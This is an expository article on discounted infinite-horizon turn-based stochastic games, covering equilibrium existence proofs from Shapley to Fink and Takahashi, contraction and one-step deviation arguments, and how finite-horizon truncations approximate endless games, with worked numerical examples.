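# Discounted infinite-horizon games with alternating moves: when equilibria exist and how these games differ from episodic ones

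## Fixed-length episodes and one endless discounted game

A stochastic game, or Markov game, moves among a set of states. In each round, the current state and the players' actions determine each player's payoff and the probability of each possible next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953 for two players who act simultaneously. In many situations, however, people take turns, as in chess or when two negotiators exchange offers. A turn-based game is a stochastic game in which each state belongs to one player, who alone chooses an action there. If the turn passes to the other player after every move, it is an alternating-move game.

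An episodic game ends after a number of rounds H that both players know in advance, and they may then start it again. An endless game has no last round, but a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward a hundred rounds ahead counts for less than 0.003% of its face value. Even so, an endless game need not behave like a long episodic one, and a game with a single decision per player is enough to show why.

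### States, owners and rewards

The model has a finite set S of states, divided into S_1, where player 1 moves, and S_2, where player 2 moves. In state s, the player who moves picks an action a from a finite set A(s). Each player i then receives a reward r_i(s,a), and play goes to state s' with probability p(s'|s,a). Both players see the state and remember all earlier moves. The game is zero-sum if r_2 = -r_1, and general-sum if the rewards can be related in any way. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) uses this model with any number of players.

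Suppose two partners own a project and take turns deciding whether to keep or sell it. Keeping it pays each partner 0.3 and passes the turn. Selling it pays the seller 1 and the other partner nothing. The game has four states, one for each partner's turn while the project runs and one for each partner's turn after a sale. After a sale, the turns keep alternating, but neither partner earns anything more.

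In the episodic game a player's payoff is the plain sum of H rewards. In the endless game the value of state s to player i is the expected discounted sum of that player's rewards from s onwards:

V_i(s) = E[ r_i(s_0,a_0) + γ r_i(s_1,a_1) + γ² r_i(s_2,a_2) + … ], with s_0 = s.

If no reward exceeds M in absolute value, the discounted sum cannot exceed M/(1−γ). Some authors, including Hansen and Nie, multiply the sum by 1−γ to put it on the scale of a single reward. This doesn't change how strategies compare, but it changes what a gain of a given size means.

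### Impatience, or a chance of stopping

γ can represent impatience, meaning that a player prefers a reward today to the same reward tomorrow, as with an interest rate. Even if players are patient, γ can represent the probability that play continues after each round. The reward in round t, counting from 0, is then received only if play has continued t times, which happens with probability γ^t, so the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum above. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) models stopping as a move, with probability 1−γ, into a state that has zero reward and that play never leaves. Under this interpretation, a game with γ = 0.9 lasts ten rounds on average.

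Shapley's original games were stopping games, in which play has a non-zero chance of ending at every step, whatever the players choose (*Stochastic game*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics). If that chance is always at least some q > 0, the expected total is at most M/q, as Kalogiannis (2021) derives in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*. Setting q = 1−γ gives the discounted bound again.

*Constant payoff in zero-sum stochastic games* (2018) treats the two readings as equivalent for all purposes. That is right for the mathematics with one constant γ, but the readings can differ as descriptions of a real situation, because a real chance of stopping often depends on what the players do. For example, a price war may bankrupt a firm that would survive in a quiet market. A single γ then misdescribes the game. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018) point out in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* that Shapley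 had already noted that similar methods can handle stopping chances that vary with state and action. *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (2026) continues the work on zero-sum games with a separate discount factor for each state.

Episodic games can be discounted too, so discounting alone doesn't separate them from endless games. If every episode has the same length and the only reward comes at its end, the discount factor γ multiplies every payoff by the same number and leaves the ranking of strategies unchanged. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states this as a theorem. When episodes can end early, discounting does matter, because it favours reaching the reward sooner.

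### Strategies, with and without a clock

In full generality a strategy can use the whole history of play. A Markov strategy uses only the current state and the round number. A stationary strategy ignores the round number as well, so that a player who returns to a state behaves there exactly as before. Sorin, in *Classification and Basic Tools*, draws the same line between the two. Either kind can be pure, with one certain action at each decision, or mixed, with fixed probabilities over several actions. (Sorin reserves "mixed" for a single random draw of a complete plan before play begins and calls randomising at each decision "behavioral". Because the players forget nothing, a theorem of Harold Kuhn makes the two equivalent.)

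There are far fewer stationary strategies than Markov strategies, which can depend on the round as well as the state. A player who owns ten states with two actions in each has 2^10 = 1,024 pure stationary strategies. In an episodic game of 20 rounds, the same player could have as many as 2^200 pure Markov strategies, with one choice for each state and round.

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the highest possible payoff against the other player's strategy. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a pair of Markov strategies, each a best response to the other from every state, including states that play never reaches. If both strategies are stationary, the equilibrium is called stationary.

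### Against a stationary opponent

If player 2 commits to a stationary strategy that picks action a in state s with probability σ_2(a|s), player 1 can average over those probabilities in each of player 2's states. The expected reward there is the sum over a of σ_2(a|s) r_1(s,a), and the chance of moving to s' is the sum over a of σ_2(a|s) p(s'|s,a). After this averaging, only chance determines what happens in player 2's states, so player 1 faces a Markov decision process, a stochastic game with a single decision-maker. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, describe the same reduction for a game in which one player has only one action in every state.

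A Markov decision process with discounting always has a pure stationary solution. To see why, start with any guess W(s) of what player 1 can earn from each state, and update it. In a state of player 1, replace W(s) by the largest value, over the available actions, of

r_1(s,a) + γ × (expected W of the next state).

In a state of player 2, the update replaces the guess with the same expression averaged over σ_2. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, their updates differ by at most γd. Under repeated updating, every initial guess therefore converges to the same W, which a further update leaves unchanged. If player 1 chooses, in each state, an action that attains the maximum for this W, the resulting strategy is pure and stationary and earns W(s) from every starting state s. No plan that uses the history can earn more. For any plan, the expected discounted rewards over the first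 n rounds plus γ^n times the expected W of the state it then reaches are at most W(s), and the contribution of later rounds shrinks with γ^n.

This is why *Blackwell-Nash Equilibrium for Discrete and Continuous Time Stochastic Games* (2016) can define equilibrium by comparing only stationary strategies. If a player cannot gain from any stationary deviation against a stationary opponent, they cannot gain from any other deviation either. This does not guarantee that two pure strategies will be best responses to each other, because each player's best response changes when the other's strategy does. The proofs from 1953 to 1964 that stationary equilibria exist had to allow mixed strategies.

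### The one-step deviation test

Checking a proposed equilibrium takes less work still. Fix a stationary pair, and let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states when both players follow it. The values solve a system of linear equations, V_i = r_i + γPV_i, where r_i lists the expected reward in each state, so V_i = (I − γP)^(−1) r_i. Now let the owner i of state s play action a once and return to the old strategy afterwards. That earns

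Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + γ × (sum over s' of p(s'|s,a) V_i(s')).

The pair is a stationary equilibrium exactly when, in every state, the owner plays only actions that maximize Q_i(s,a). An owner who mixes must therefore be indifferent between the actions in the mix.

A player who cannot gain from any single deviation cannot gain from several together. Hansen and colleagues prove this for zero-sum games. Let D(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) − V_i(s) be the gain from a single deviation. A player's total gain from switching to another strategy equals the expected discounted sum of these D's along the new course of play, because the intermediate values cancel. If no D is positive, the player cannot gain from any combination of deviations. If some D is positive, changing the action in that one state already raises the player's value there. The opponent's strategy is fixed and only one player's payoff matters, so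 the argument also works in general-sum games.

With γ = 0.9, if both partners always keep the project, each has value 0.3/(1−0.9) = 3. Selling would bring only 1, so this is an equilibrium. Always selling is also an equilibrium. The partner on the move gets 1 by selling, while keeping the project would bring 0.3 now and nothing later, because the other partner sells next. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each partner keeps with probability 35/54, or about 65 percent, so that keeping and selling are both worth exactly 1 to whoever is on the move.

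### Playing without a last round

Backward induction finds an equilibrium in an episodic game. In the last round, H, the owner of each state picks the action with the largest immediate reward. This determines the value of every state in round H, which lets the owners in round H−1 compare their actions, and so on back to the first round. Since only one player chooses in each state, that player never needs to randomize, so an episodic turn-based game always has a pure Markov perfect equilibrium.

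Applied to the partners, the method starts in the last round, where the partner on the move sells because selling yields 1 and keeping yields only 0.3. One round earlier, the partner on the move sells too, because keeping yields 0.3 and then nothing once the other partner sells. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the first partner to move sells immediately, however large H is. An episode of exactly ten rounds therefore has only one Markov perfect equilibrium, which is to sell at once. An endless game with γ = 0.9 also lasts ten rounds on average if γ is read as the probability of continuing, but the partners don't know which round will be the last. Keeping the project for good is then an equilibrium as well, and it remains one for any γ of at least 0.7.

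Backward induction doesn't work in the endless game because there is no last round to start from. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019) covers both cases for zero-sum games. The values of the n-round game are computed from those of the game with n−1 rounds, starting with values of zero for the game with no rounds. In the discounted game, the same unknown values appear on both sides of the equation, so one has to solve for them all together. The solution is unique in a zero-sum game but may not be in a general-sum game, as in the partners' game, which has three equilibria. Between 1972 and 1983, a separate line of research developed on what can still be learned about the endless game from longer and longer finite ones.

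Having no last round also makes the endless game simpler, because the actions, rewards and discounted future that follow a visit to a state are the same in round 5 as in round 5,000. *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2013) calls subgames that start at the same state "strategically equivalent". Players can therefore ignore the round number, though they don't have to. In an episode, ignoring it often lowers their payoff. Suppose partner 2 always keeps the project. In an H-round episode, partner 1 does best to keep it too until partner 1's own last turn, and then sell. No stationary strategy can do this if partner 1 has two or more turns. In the endless game with γ = 0.9, partner 1 compares the same two values, 3 and 1, at every turn and never sells. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (Kalogiannis and Panageas, 2023) notes more generally that with finite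 H a stationary solution may not exist even for a single player, and uses round-dependent strategies in that case.

### Why strict alternation costs nothing

Turn-based games, unlike alternating-move games, allow a player to move several times in a row. One can still turn any endless turn-based game into an alternating one by adding states in which the player to move has only one action. However, passing the turn takes an odd number of alternating steps and keeping it takes an even number, so the two kinds of move cannot take equally long, and without a correction the future would be discounted differently after each.

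A chance of stopping supplies the correction. Choose β so that β³ = γ, and let β be the discount factor of the new game. The player on the move chooses as before and both players receive the old rewards at once. Play draws the next original state s' with the old probabilities, and then takes one of two routes:

- If s' belongs to the other player, play passes through two one-action states before it reaches s'. The move takes three steps, and the discount is β³ = γ.
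- If s' belongs to the same player, play passes through one state of the other player, which takes two steps. From there it continues to s' with probability β, and otherwise enters a zero-reward cycle. The discount is β² and the chance of continuing is β, which together give β³ = γ again.

For example, if γ = 0.729, then β = 0.9, and both routes multiply the value of future play by 0.729. The zero-reward cycle has two states, one for each player, so the turn keeps alternating even after play has in effect stopped. Hansen and Nie use the same device in their alternating games. It is enough to add three states for each original state, plus the two in the cycle, so a game with n states becomes one with 4n + 2.

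The original states satisfy the same value equations in both games, so they have the same values. Players have no choices in the extra states, so each stationary strategy in one game corresponds to exactly one in the other of the same type, pure or mixed. The one-step test gives the same result for corresponding strategies. Therefore, if a turn-based game has no pure stationary equilibrium, neither does the alternating-move game built from it.

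The new game has a discount factor closer to 1. For example, γ = 1/2 becomes β of about 0.79, so a theorem about one particular discount factor does not transfer automatically. If payoffs carry the factor 1−γ, the new game uses 1−β instead, which shrinks every gain from deviating, though never to less than a third of its former size. This matters for ε-equilibria, in which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. The construction also relies on the absence of a deadline. In an episodic game, H original moves would take anywhere from 2H to 3H steps depending on the path, so a fixed last round would cut some paths short unless the states also recorded how many original moves the players had made.

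## 1953 to 1964: the proofs that stationary equilibria exist

When only one player makes choices, repeated updating leads to a single set of values and a pure stationary strategy that attains them. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, showed that the method also works for two players if the game is zero-sum. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit Shapley with the first general dynamic model of a game. A proof for general-sum games required a different method and came only in 1964.

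### One player maximizes, the other minimizes

In a zero-sum game it is enough to keep track of player 1's side. Let r(s,a) be player 1's reward, which player 2 pays, and let V(s) be a guess at what player 1 can expect in total from state s. The update T replaces V by a new guess TV. In player 1's states, (TV)(s) is the largest value, over the available actions, of

r(s,a) + γ × (sum over s' of p(s'|s,a) V(s')).

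In player 2's states, it is the smallest value of the same expression.

Suppose two guesses V and W differ by at most d in every state. For any single action, the expression above then differs by at most γd between V and W, because the reward is the same and the rest is γ times an average of values that differ by at most d. In a state s where player 1 moves, let a be the best action under V. Under W, a is worth at least (TV)(s) − γd, and the best action is worth at least as much as a, so (TW)(s) ≥ (TV)(s) − γd. Swapping V and W gives (TV)(s) ≥ (TW)(s) − γd. The argument for player 2's states is the same with the inequalities reversed. So TV and TW differ by at most γd in every state.

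Mathematicians call such a map a contraction. As in the one-player case, repeated updating therefore converges from any guess to some V* with TV* = V*. V* is the only such point, because two of them at distance d would satisfy d ≤ γd, which forces d to be zero.

In Shapley's games the players move simultaneously, so each state has a table of payoffs, one for each pair of actions. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that every such table has a value, an amount that player 1 can secure and player 2 can hold player 1 to, though both may have to randomize. If no entry of the table changes by more than γd, neither does its value. Kalogiannis derives the contraction from this fact. In a turn-based game the table has only one row or one column, so its value is its smallest or largest entry, and the player who moves can obtain it without randomizing. As Hansen and Nie point out, Shapley had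 noticed that optimal strategies are pure in this case.

### From the fixed point to optimal strategies

Let player 1 choose, in each state, an action that attains the maximum for V*, and let player 2 choose one that attains the minimum. Both strategies are pure and stationary. Sorin gives a short proof in *Discounted Stochastic Games* that they are also optimal.

Suppose player 1 follows this strategy while player 2 does anything at all, including reacting to the whole history. Whatever state s_t play has reached, the expected value of r(s_t,a_t) + γV*(s_{t+1}) is at least V*(s_t). In player 1's states the two are equal, and in player 2's states V*(s_t) is the minimum over player 2's actions, so no other action can give less. Multiplying by γ^t and adding up the first n rounds makes the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

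E[r_0 + γr_1 + … + γ^(n−1) r_{n−1}] + γ^n E[V*(s_n)] ≥ V*(s_0).

The last term on the left vanishes as n grows, so player 1 secures at least V*(s_0). The same argument with the inequality reversed shows that player 2 can hold player 1's payoff to at most V*(s_0). V* is therefore the value of the game, and the two strategies form a pure stationary equilibrium. Sorin's proof also shows that a player whose choice in every state is within ε of the best loses at most ε/(1−γ) overall.

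All equilibria of a zero-sum game have these same values. Ties may give a player several optimal strategies, but each of them forms an equilibrium with every optimal strategy of the opponent.

In retelling Shapley's proof, Kalogiannis uses a second argument to show that the stationary strategies are optimal. Suppose the game stops after n rounds and player 2 then pays V*(s), where s is the state reached, discounted like any other payment at that date. The stationary strategies are optimal in this finite game, and its value is V* for every n. Without the final payment, the value of the n-round game differs from V* by at most γ^n M/(1−γ), where M is the largest reward in absolute value. So in a discounted zero-sum game a distant deadline hardly affects the value, though it can change what players do in the last few rounds.

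### A game with two states

For example, let γ = 1/2, and let two players alternate. On player 1's turn, player 1 can collect 5 from player 2 and end the game, or collect 2 and pass the turn. On player 2's turn, player 2 can pay 9 and end the game, or pay 5 and pass the turn. Nothing changes hands after the game ends. Starting from a guess of zero, four updates give these values:

| Updates | Value at player 1's turn | Value at player 2's turn | Player 1's best action | Largest error |
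|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | end | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | end | 1 |
| 3 | 5.75 | 7.5 | pass | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5.75 | 7.875 | pass | 0.25 |

In the third update, for instance, player 1 compares the 5 from ending the game to the 2 + 7.5/2 = 5.75 from passing. The values converge to 6 and 8, which satisfy both equations because 2 + 8/2 = 6 is more than 5 and 5 + 6/2 = 8 is less than 9. Both players therefore always pass in the endless game. The error at least halves with every update, as the proof shows it must.

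Because the first guess was zero, the values after n updates are those of the game with n rounds left. Player 1 ends the game when one or two rounds are left but passes when there are three or more. The optimal strategy in the episodic game therefore depends on how many rounds are left, but only near the end.

One can bound the error without knowing V*. The distance from the latest guess to V* is at most γ/(1−γ) times the size of the latest change. When γ = 1/2, this bound equals the size of the change. The fourth update changed the values by at most 0.375, so the error was at most 0.375, and the true error was 0.25.

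### Why the contraction fails in general-sum games

In a general-sum game, each state has two values, V_1 and V_2, one for each player. The natural update picks the action that is best for the state's owner and sets both players' values to what they get from that action. The partners' game, with γ = 0.9, shows that this update is not a contraction. If both partners always keep the project, it is worth 3 to each of them at every turn. If both always sell, it is worth 1 to the partner on the move and 0 to the other. The update leaves both sets of values unchanged, so they stay at distance 3, whereas a contraction with factor γ would bring them to within 2.7 of each other.

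The cause is the value to the player who is not moving. Suppose the guess is that the project is worth 1 to the partner on the move and 0.77 to the other. Keeping it is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.77 = 0.993 to the partner on the move, slightly less than the 1 from selling, so that partner sells and the other gets nothing. If the guess is 0.79, keeping is worth 1.011, so the partner on the move keeps the project and the other gets 0.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. Changing the guess by 0.02 has changed the other partner's value by 1.2. Keeping and selling are worth the same when the guess is 7/9, and two guesses closer to 7/9, one on each side, would give an equally large jump from a smaller difference.

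This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, where two actions that are nearly equal for one player are nearly equal for the other. Sorin mentions that general-sum games also lose monotonicity. In a zero-sum game, higher guesses never lead to lower updates. In a general-sum game, player 1 may switch to an action because its prospects for player 1 have improved, and this may leave player 2 worse off.

In 1998 Hu and Wellman proposed a learning method for general-sum stochastic games. Their convergence proof relied on a lemma that the method's update was a contraction. *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gives a counterexample to the lemma and stronger assumptions under which it holds.

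Jumps do no harm in a game with a finite number of rounds, because backward induction never needs the values of two successive rounds to agree. Kearns, Mansour and Singh extend backward induction to general-sum games with simultaneous moves, using a rule that selects one equilibrium whenever a round has several. In a turn-based game, such a rule only has to break ties. In the infinite-horizon game, the values of successive rounds do have to agree, and a jump can take the update past the point where they would.

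### A fixed point among strategies

*Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) had already shown that every one-shot game, in which the players act once and simultaneously, has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if the number of actions is finite. Nash's proof finds a fixed point among strategies, using a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941. *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* (Fink, 1964) did the same for stochastic games. Its motivating example is a group of firms that compete for a market period after period, where each period's situation depends partly on chance and partly on what the firms did before. Fink allows any number of players, who may have different discount factors. With two players who take turns and share one γ, the proof goes as follows.

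Let x_1 and x_2 be stationary strategies of players 1 and 2, and let X be the set of all such pairs (x_1, x_2). X is closed, bounded, and convex. Convex means that the average of two pairs in X, taken state by state, is also in X. In the partners' game, each partner chooses only the probability of keeping the project, so X is a square.

When x_2 is fixed, player 1 faces a one-player problem with one best attainable value W_1(s) for each state s. Let B_1(x_2) be the set of player 1's best responses to x_2, and let B_2(x_1) be the set of player 2's best responses to x_1. By the one-step test, a strategy is in B_1(x_2) exactly when, in each of player 1's states, it uses only actions that maximize r_1(s,a) + γ × (expected W_1 of the next state). The best-response map B sends (x_1, x_2) to the set of all pairs (y_1, y_2) with y_1 in B_1(x_2) and y_2 in B_2(x_1). A stationary equilibrium is a pair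 (x_1, x_2) that belongs to B(x_1, x_2).

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a pair exists if three conditions hold:

- B(x_1, x_2) is never empty. This holds because each state has finitely many actions, so at least one of them attains the maximum.
- B(x_1, x_2) is always convex.
- B has a closed graph. If pairs x^n converge to x, and best responses y^n to them converge to y, then y must be a best response to x.

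A player's payoff is not linear in a stationary strategy, because a partner who raises the probability of keeping the project raises it at every later turn as well. The one-step test shows that the set of best responses is still convex. In each state, the best responses are all the ways of dividing probability among the maximizing actions, and an average of two such divisions is another one. Convexity would fail if only pure strategies were allowed, because a partner who is indifferent between keeping and selling would have two pure best responses whose average is a mixed strategy.

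The closed graph depends on γ being below 1. Suppose a small change in x_2 changes player 1's update of the old values W_1 by at most η. Let D be the distance between the old and new best attainable values. The new update multiplies distances by at most γ, so D ≤ η + γD, and hence D ≤ η/(1−γ). Small changes in the opponent's strategy therefore cause only small changes in what a player can earn. If the limit y gives an action positive probability, then so does y^n for large enough n. That action is therefore maximizing against x^n and, by continuity, against x.

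The value of a fixed pair of strategies is continuous for the same reason. Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, writes it as a ratio of polynomials in the data of the game, and the denominator is never zero for γ below 1. Long-run average rewards, however, can be discontinuous. Suppose partner 1 always keeps the project and partner 2 sells it with probability q on each of their turns. With γ = 0.9, the project is worth 3 to partner 1 on their turn if q = 0, about 2.99 if q = 0.001 and about 2.86 if q = 0.01. But partner 1's long-run average reward per round is 0.3 if q = 0 and zero for every positive q, because the project is then certain to be sold eventually.

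The partners' game also illustrates Kakutani's theorem. If partner 2 keeps the project with a probability below 35/54, partner 1's best response is to sell. If the probability is above 35/54, partner 1's best response is to keep the project, and at exactly 35/54 any probability of keeping it is a best response. A graph of partner 1's best responses is therefore flat at 0, rises vertically at 35/54 and continues flat at 1. Partner 2's graph is the same with the axes exchanged. The two graphs meet at three points, which are the game's equilibria. Without mixed strategies the vertical piece would be missing, and in other games two graphs with such gaps may not meet.

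### A best response from every state

Fink's condition applies to each player in every state, so each player's strategy is a best response from every starting state, not just one, and the equilibrium is Markov perfect.

For example, suppose player 1 can stay out of a market, which ends the game with 0 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. If player 1 enters, player 2 either fights, and each gets −1, or shares the market, and each gets 1. If player 2 plans to fight, player 1 does best to stay out. Player 2 then never has to carry out the plan, so from the starting state neither player can gain by deviating. But on player 2's turn, fighting gives player 2 −1 and sharing gives 1, so this pair of strategies is not a Markov perfect equilibrium. The only Markov perfect equilibrium is for player 1 to enter and player 2 to share. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov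 perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, cite this absence of empty threats as a reason for wanting a stationary equilibrium.

Fink's proof also works if the rules restrict the probabilities that players may use, as long as the permitted set in each state is closed and convex. For example, an equilibrium still exists if players must give every action at least 1% probability in each state that offers a choice. Each player's strategy is then a best response among the permitted ones. Fink adds that the results for two players are Shapley's, but this is true only if the game is zero-sum.

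### Fixed points that include the values

*Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games* (Takahashi, 1964) appeared in the same journal volume as Fink's paper, and Takahashi calls the two proofs closely related. Takahashi's games have a positive chance of stopping in every round instead of a discount factor. They also allow infinitely many actions, provided the action sets are compact and the rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the actions. The proof for infinite action sets requires a more general version of Kakutani's theorem.

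Takahashi's map takes a guess at the values and a pair of strategies, and returns the best value each player can obtain in a single step, along with all the strategies that obtain it. At a fixed point the values are consistent with the strategies, and adding up the one-step inequalities over time shows that no player can gain by deviating. Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues later built on this map in *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (2021) to classify the problem of computing an exact equilibrium.

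For two players who take turns, Hansen and Nie remove the strategies from the map entirely. When the owner of a state is indifferent between several actions, the map allows the other player's value to be anything between the lowest and the highest that those actions would give. The jump that ruled out a contraction becomes an interval, so the map again sends each point to a convex set and has a closed graph. The owner's probabilities then follow from the values at a fixed point.

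In the partners' game, the partner on the move is indifferent between selling and keeping the project when it is worth 1 to that partner and 7/9 to the other, because 0.3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. Selling would then give the other partner 0 and keeping would give 1.2, and 7/9 lies between these values. To give the other partner exactly 7/9, the partner on the move must keep the project with probability (7/9)/1.2 = 35/54. Randomizing doesn't help the partner who does it, but it gives the other partner the value that makes the first one indifferent.

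### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem of 1964 guarantees at least one stationary equilibrium, but there may be several, with very different payoffs. In the partners' game, the partner on the move gets 3 in one equilibrium and 1 in the other two. Players also cannot combine strategies from different equilibria, although they can in a zero-sum game. If partner 1 always keeps the project, expecting partner 2 to do the same, but partner 2 always sells, partner 1 gets 0.3 on the first turn and nothing afterwards, instead of the 1 it would have got by selling at once.

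The theorem also doesn't guarantee a pure equilibrium, even when players take turns. In the partners' game, each partner becomes more willing to keep the project when the other does, and the best-response graphs meet at two corners of the square. If one player wanted to match and the other wanted to avoid a match, the graphs could cross only in the interior, where both players randomize. A turn-based game published in 2005 has this property.

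Finally, Kakutani's theorem provides no method for finding the equilibrium. Deng and colleagues give a second existence proof with an explicit formula, modelled on one that Nash used for one-shot games. With Q_i(s,a) and V_i(s) as in the one-step test, let g(a) be the larger of 0 and Q_i(s,a) − V_i(s), the gain from playing a once. The formula replaces the probability x(a) of each action by

(x(a) + g(a)) / (1 + sum over b of g(b)).

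This map is continuous and single-valued, so the simpler fixed-point theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer applies. The map's fixed points are exactly the stationary equilibria. V_i(s) is an average of Q_i(s,a) over the actions that player i uses in state s, so at least one of those actions has zero gain. The map lowers that action's probability unless all the other gains are zero too, so at a fixed point every gain is zero.

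But applying the formula repeatedly need not lead to a given equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, both partners keep the project with probability 35/54, or about 0.65. If they start at 0.5, one application lowers the probability to about 0.45, and if they start at 0.7, it raises it to about 0.71, so both steps lead away from the equilibrium. Deng and colleagues derive a bound on how sharply the formula's output can change with the strategies. This bound is proportional to 1/(1−γ)², so it grows a hundredfold when γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99. Complexity results from 2022 onwards confirm that finding an equilibrium is generally much harder than checking one.

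## 1972 to 1983: what longer and longer finite games show about the endless one

The fixed-point theorems prove that an endless game has an equilibrium but don't provide a way to find it. Backward induction finds an equilibrium in any turn-based game with finitely many rounds, states and actions, so one could try solving a very long finite game and using its solution in the endless one. Ingolf Ståhl analysed bargaining with a deadline in 1972, and Ariel Rubinstein solved a version without a deadline in 1982. In 1983, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed how the equilibria of longer and longer finite games relate to those of the endless game.

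### Solving from the last round back

In *Dynamic games with (almost) perfect information*, He and Sun (2020) trace backward induction to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 work on games in which players take turns. They credit Reinhard Selten (1965) with the corresponding existence result for finite games with simultaneous moves.

From here on, the finite game uses the same discount factor γ as the endless one, so that the two are comparable. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Ding (2026) also lets the rewards and transition probabilities change from round to round. Backward induction can handle this because it treats each round separately.

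The resulting equilibrium is pure, but its actions depend on how many rounds are left. In the zero-sum game with two states, this affects only the last two rounds, so adding rounds soon stops changing what players do early on. In some general-sum games, including a turn-based game published in 2005, the early actions keep changing no matter how many rounds are added.

### How much a distant end can matter

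Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and take an equilibrium of the H-round game. In the endless game, let the players follow it for H rounds and then do anything at all. The rewards after round H are worth at least 0 and at most

γ^H + γ^(H+1) + … = γ^H/(1−γ).

A deviation by player 1 earns at most γ^H/(1−γ) more in the endless game than in the first H rounds, where it earns no more than the equilibrium strategy. The equilibrium strategy earns at least as much in the endless game as in those rounds, because later rewards are never negative. Player 1 therefore gains at most γ^H/(1−γ) by deviating, and the same holds for player 2. So the equilibrium of the H-round game is an ε-equilibrium of the endless game, measured from the start, with ε = γ^H/(1−γ).

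The table gives the number of rounds that makes this bound small enough:

| γ | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 66 | 88 |
| 0.99 | 688 | 917 | 1,146 |
| 0.999 | 9,206 | 11,508 | 13,809 |

Each further decimal place of accuracy takes about 22 more rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 229 more at γ = 0.99. For a fixed γ, the computation is quick. With 100 states and five actions in each, one round takes at most 50,000 multiplications per player, so 917 rounds take at most about 46 million. The number of rounds grows slightly faster than 1/(1−γ) as γ approaches 1. If payoffs are multiplied by 1−γ, the bound becomes γ^H, and an ε of 0.01 on that scale takes only 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

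### Small from the start, large when the time comes

This is much easier than finding a stationary equilibrium, but the result is weaker. With n rounds of the finite game left, the same argument bounds the gain from deviating by γ^n/(1−γ), which is no longer small when n is small.

In the game with two states, suppose the players solve a 20-round game in which player 1 moves first, and plan to always pass if play continues after round 20. In round 19, player 1 ends the game and collects 5. Passing would be worth 6, since player 2 would also pass. Player 1 therefore gives up 1, but discounted to the first round, this loss is only 1/2^18, or about 0.000004.

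Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, name the two ways of measuring the gain from a deviation. In an ex ante perfect ε-equilibrium, no deviation after any history gains more than ε in value at the start of the game. In a contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium, no deviation gains more than ε in value at the moment it begins. They illustrate the difference with a two-player prisoner's dilemma repeated N+1 times with simultaneous moves. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Both players cooperate until someone defects, and defect from then on. If γ is close enough to 1, the only profitable deviation is to defect in the last round, which gains 1 in value at that round and γ^N in value at the start. Cooperation throughout is therefore an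 ex ante perfect ε-equilibrium once γ^N is below ε. But for any ε below 1, the only contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium is to defect in every round.

The contemporaneous version is better for a modeller who is unsure of the exact payoffs. Mailath and colleagues prove that a pure strategy pair passes this test if and only if it is an exact equilibrium, after every history, of some game whose payoffs differ from the original game's by at most ε/2.

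A longer horizon makes the early rounds accurate in this sense too. With γ = 0.9, players who solve a game of K + 66 rounds cannot gain more than 0.01 by deviating in any of the first K rounds, even when the gain is measured at that round. Players could instead solve a new H-round game in every round, so that the end never comes closer. This works in zero-sum games if H is large enough, but in a general-sum game it may fail for every H. If ties are always broken in the same way, the owner of a state solves the same H-round problem on each visit, so the players end up with a pure stationary pair. If no such pair is an equilibrium, then for each pair, some player can gain by deviating. There are only finitely many pairs, so the smallest of these gains is a fixed positive amount that a longer horizon doesn't reduce.

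### Continuity at infinity

Getting an exact equilibrium of the endless game requires letting H go to infinity. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if each player's strategy is a best response after every history. *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2008, a reprint of their 1983 article) shows that the subgame-perfect equilibria of endless games are limits of subgame-perfect ε-equilibria of truncated games, as H grows and ε shrinks to zero. Markov perfect equilibria are the subgame-perfect equilibria in which both players use Markov strategies.

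The result requires payoffs that are continuous at infinity, which means two strategy pairs give nearly the same payoffs if they agree for long enough. Discounting guarantees this when rewards are bounded. With rewards between 0 and 1, pairs that agree in the first n rounds give payoffs that differ by at most γ^n/(1−γ).

If any equilibrium of the endless game is cut off after round H, no player can gain more than γ^H/(1−γ), measured from the start, by deviating in the H-round game. This follows from the same reasoning as the truncation bound. The bound goes to zero as H grows.

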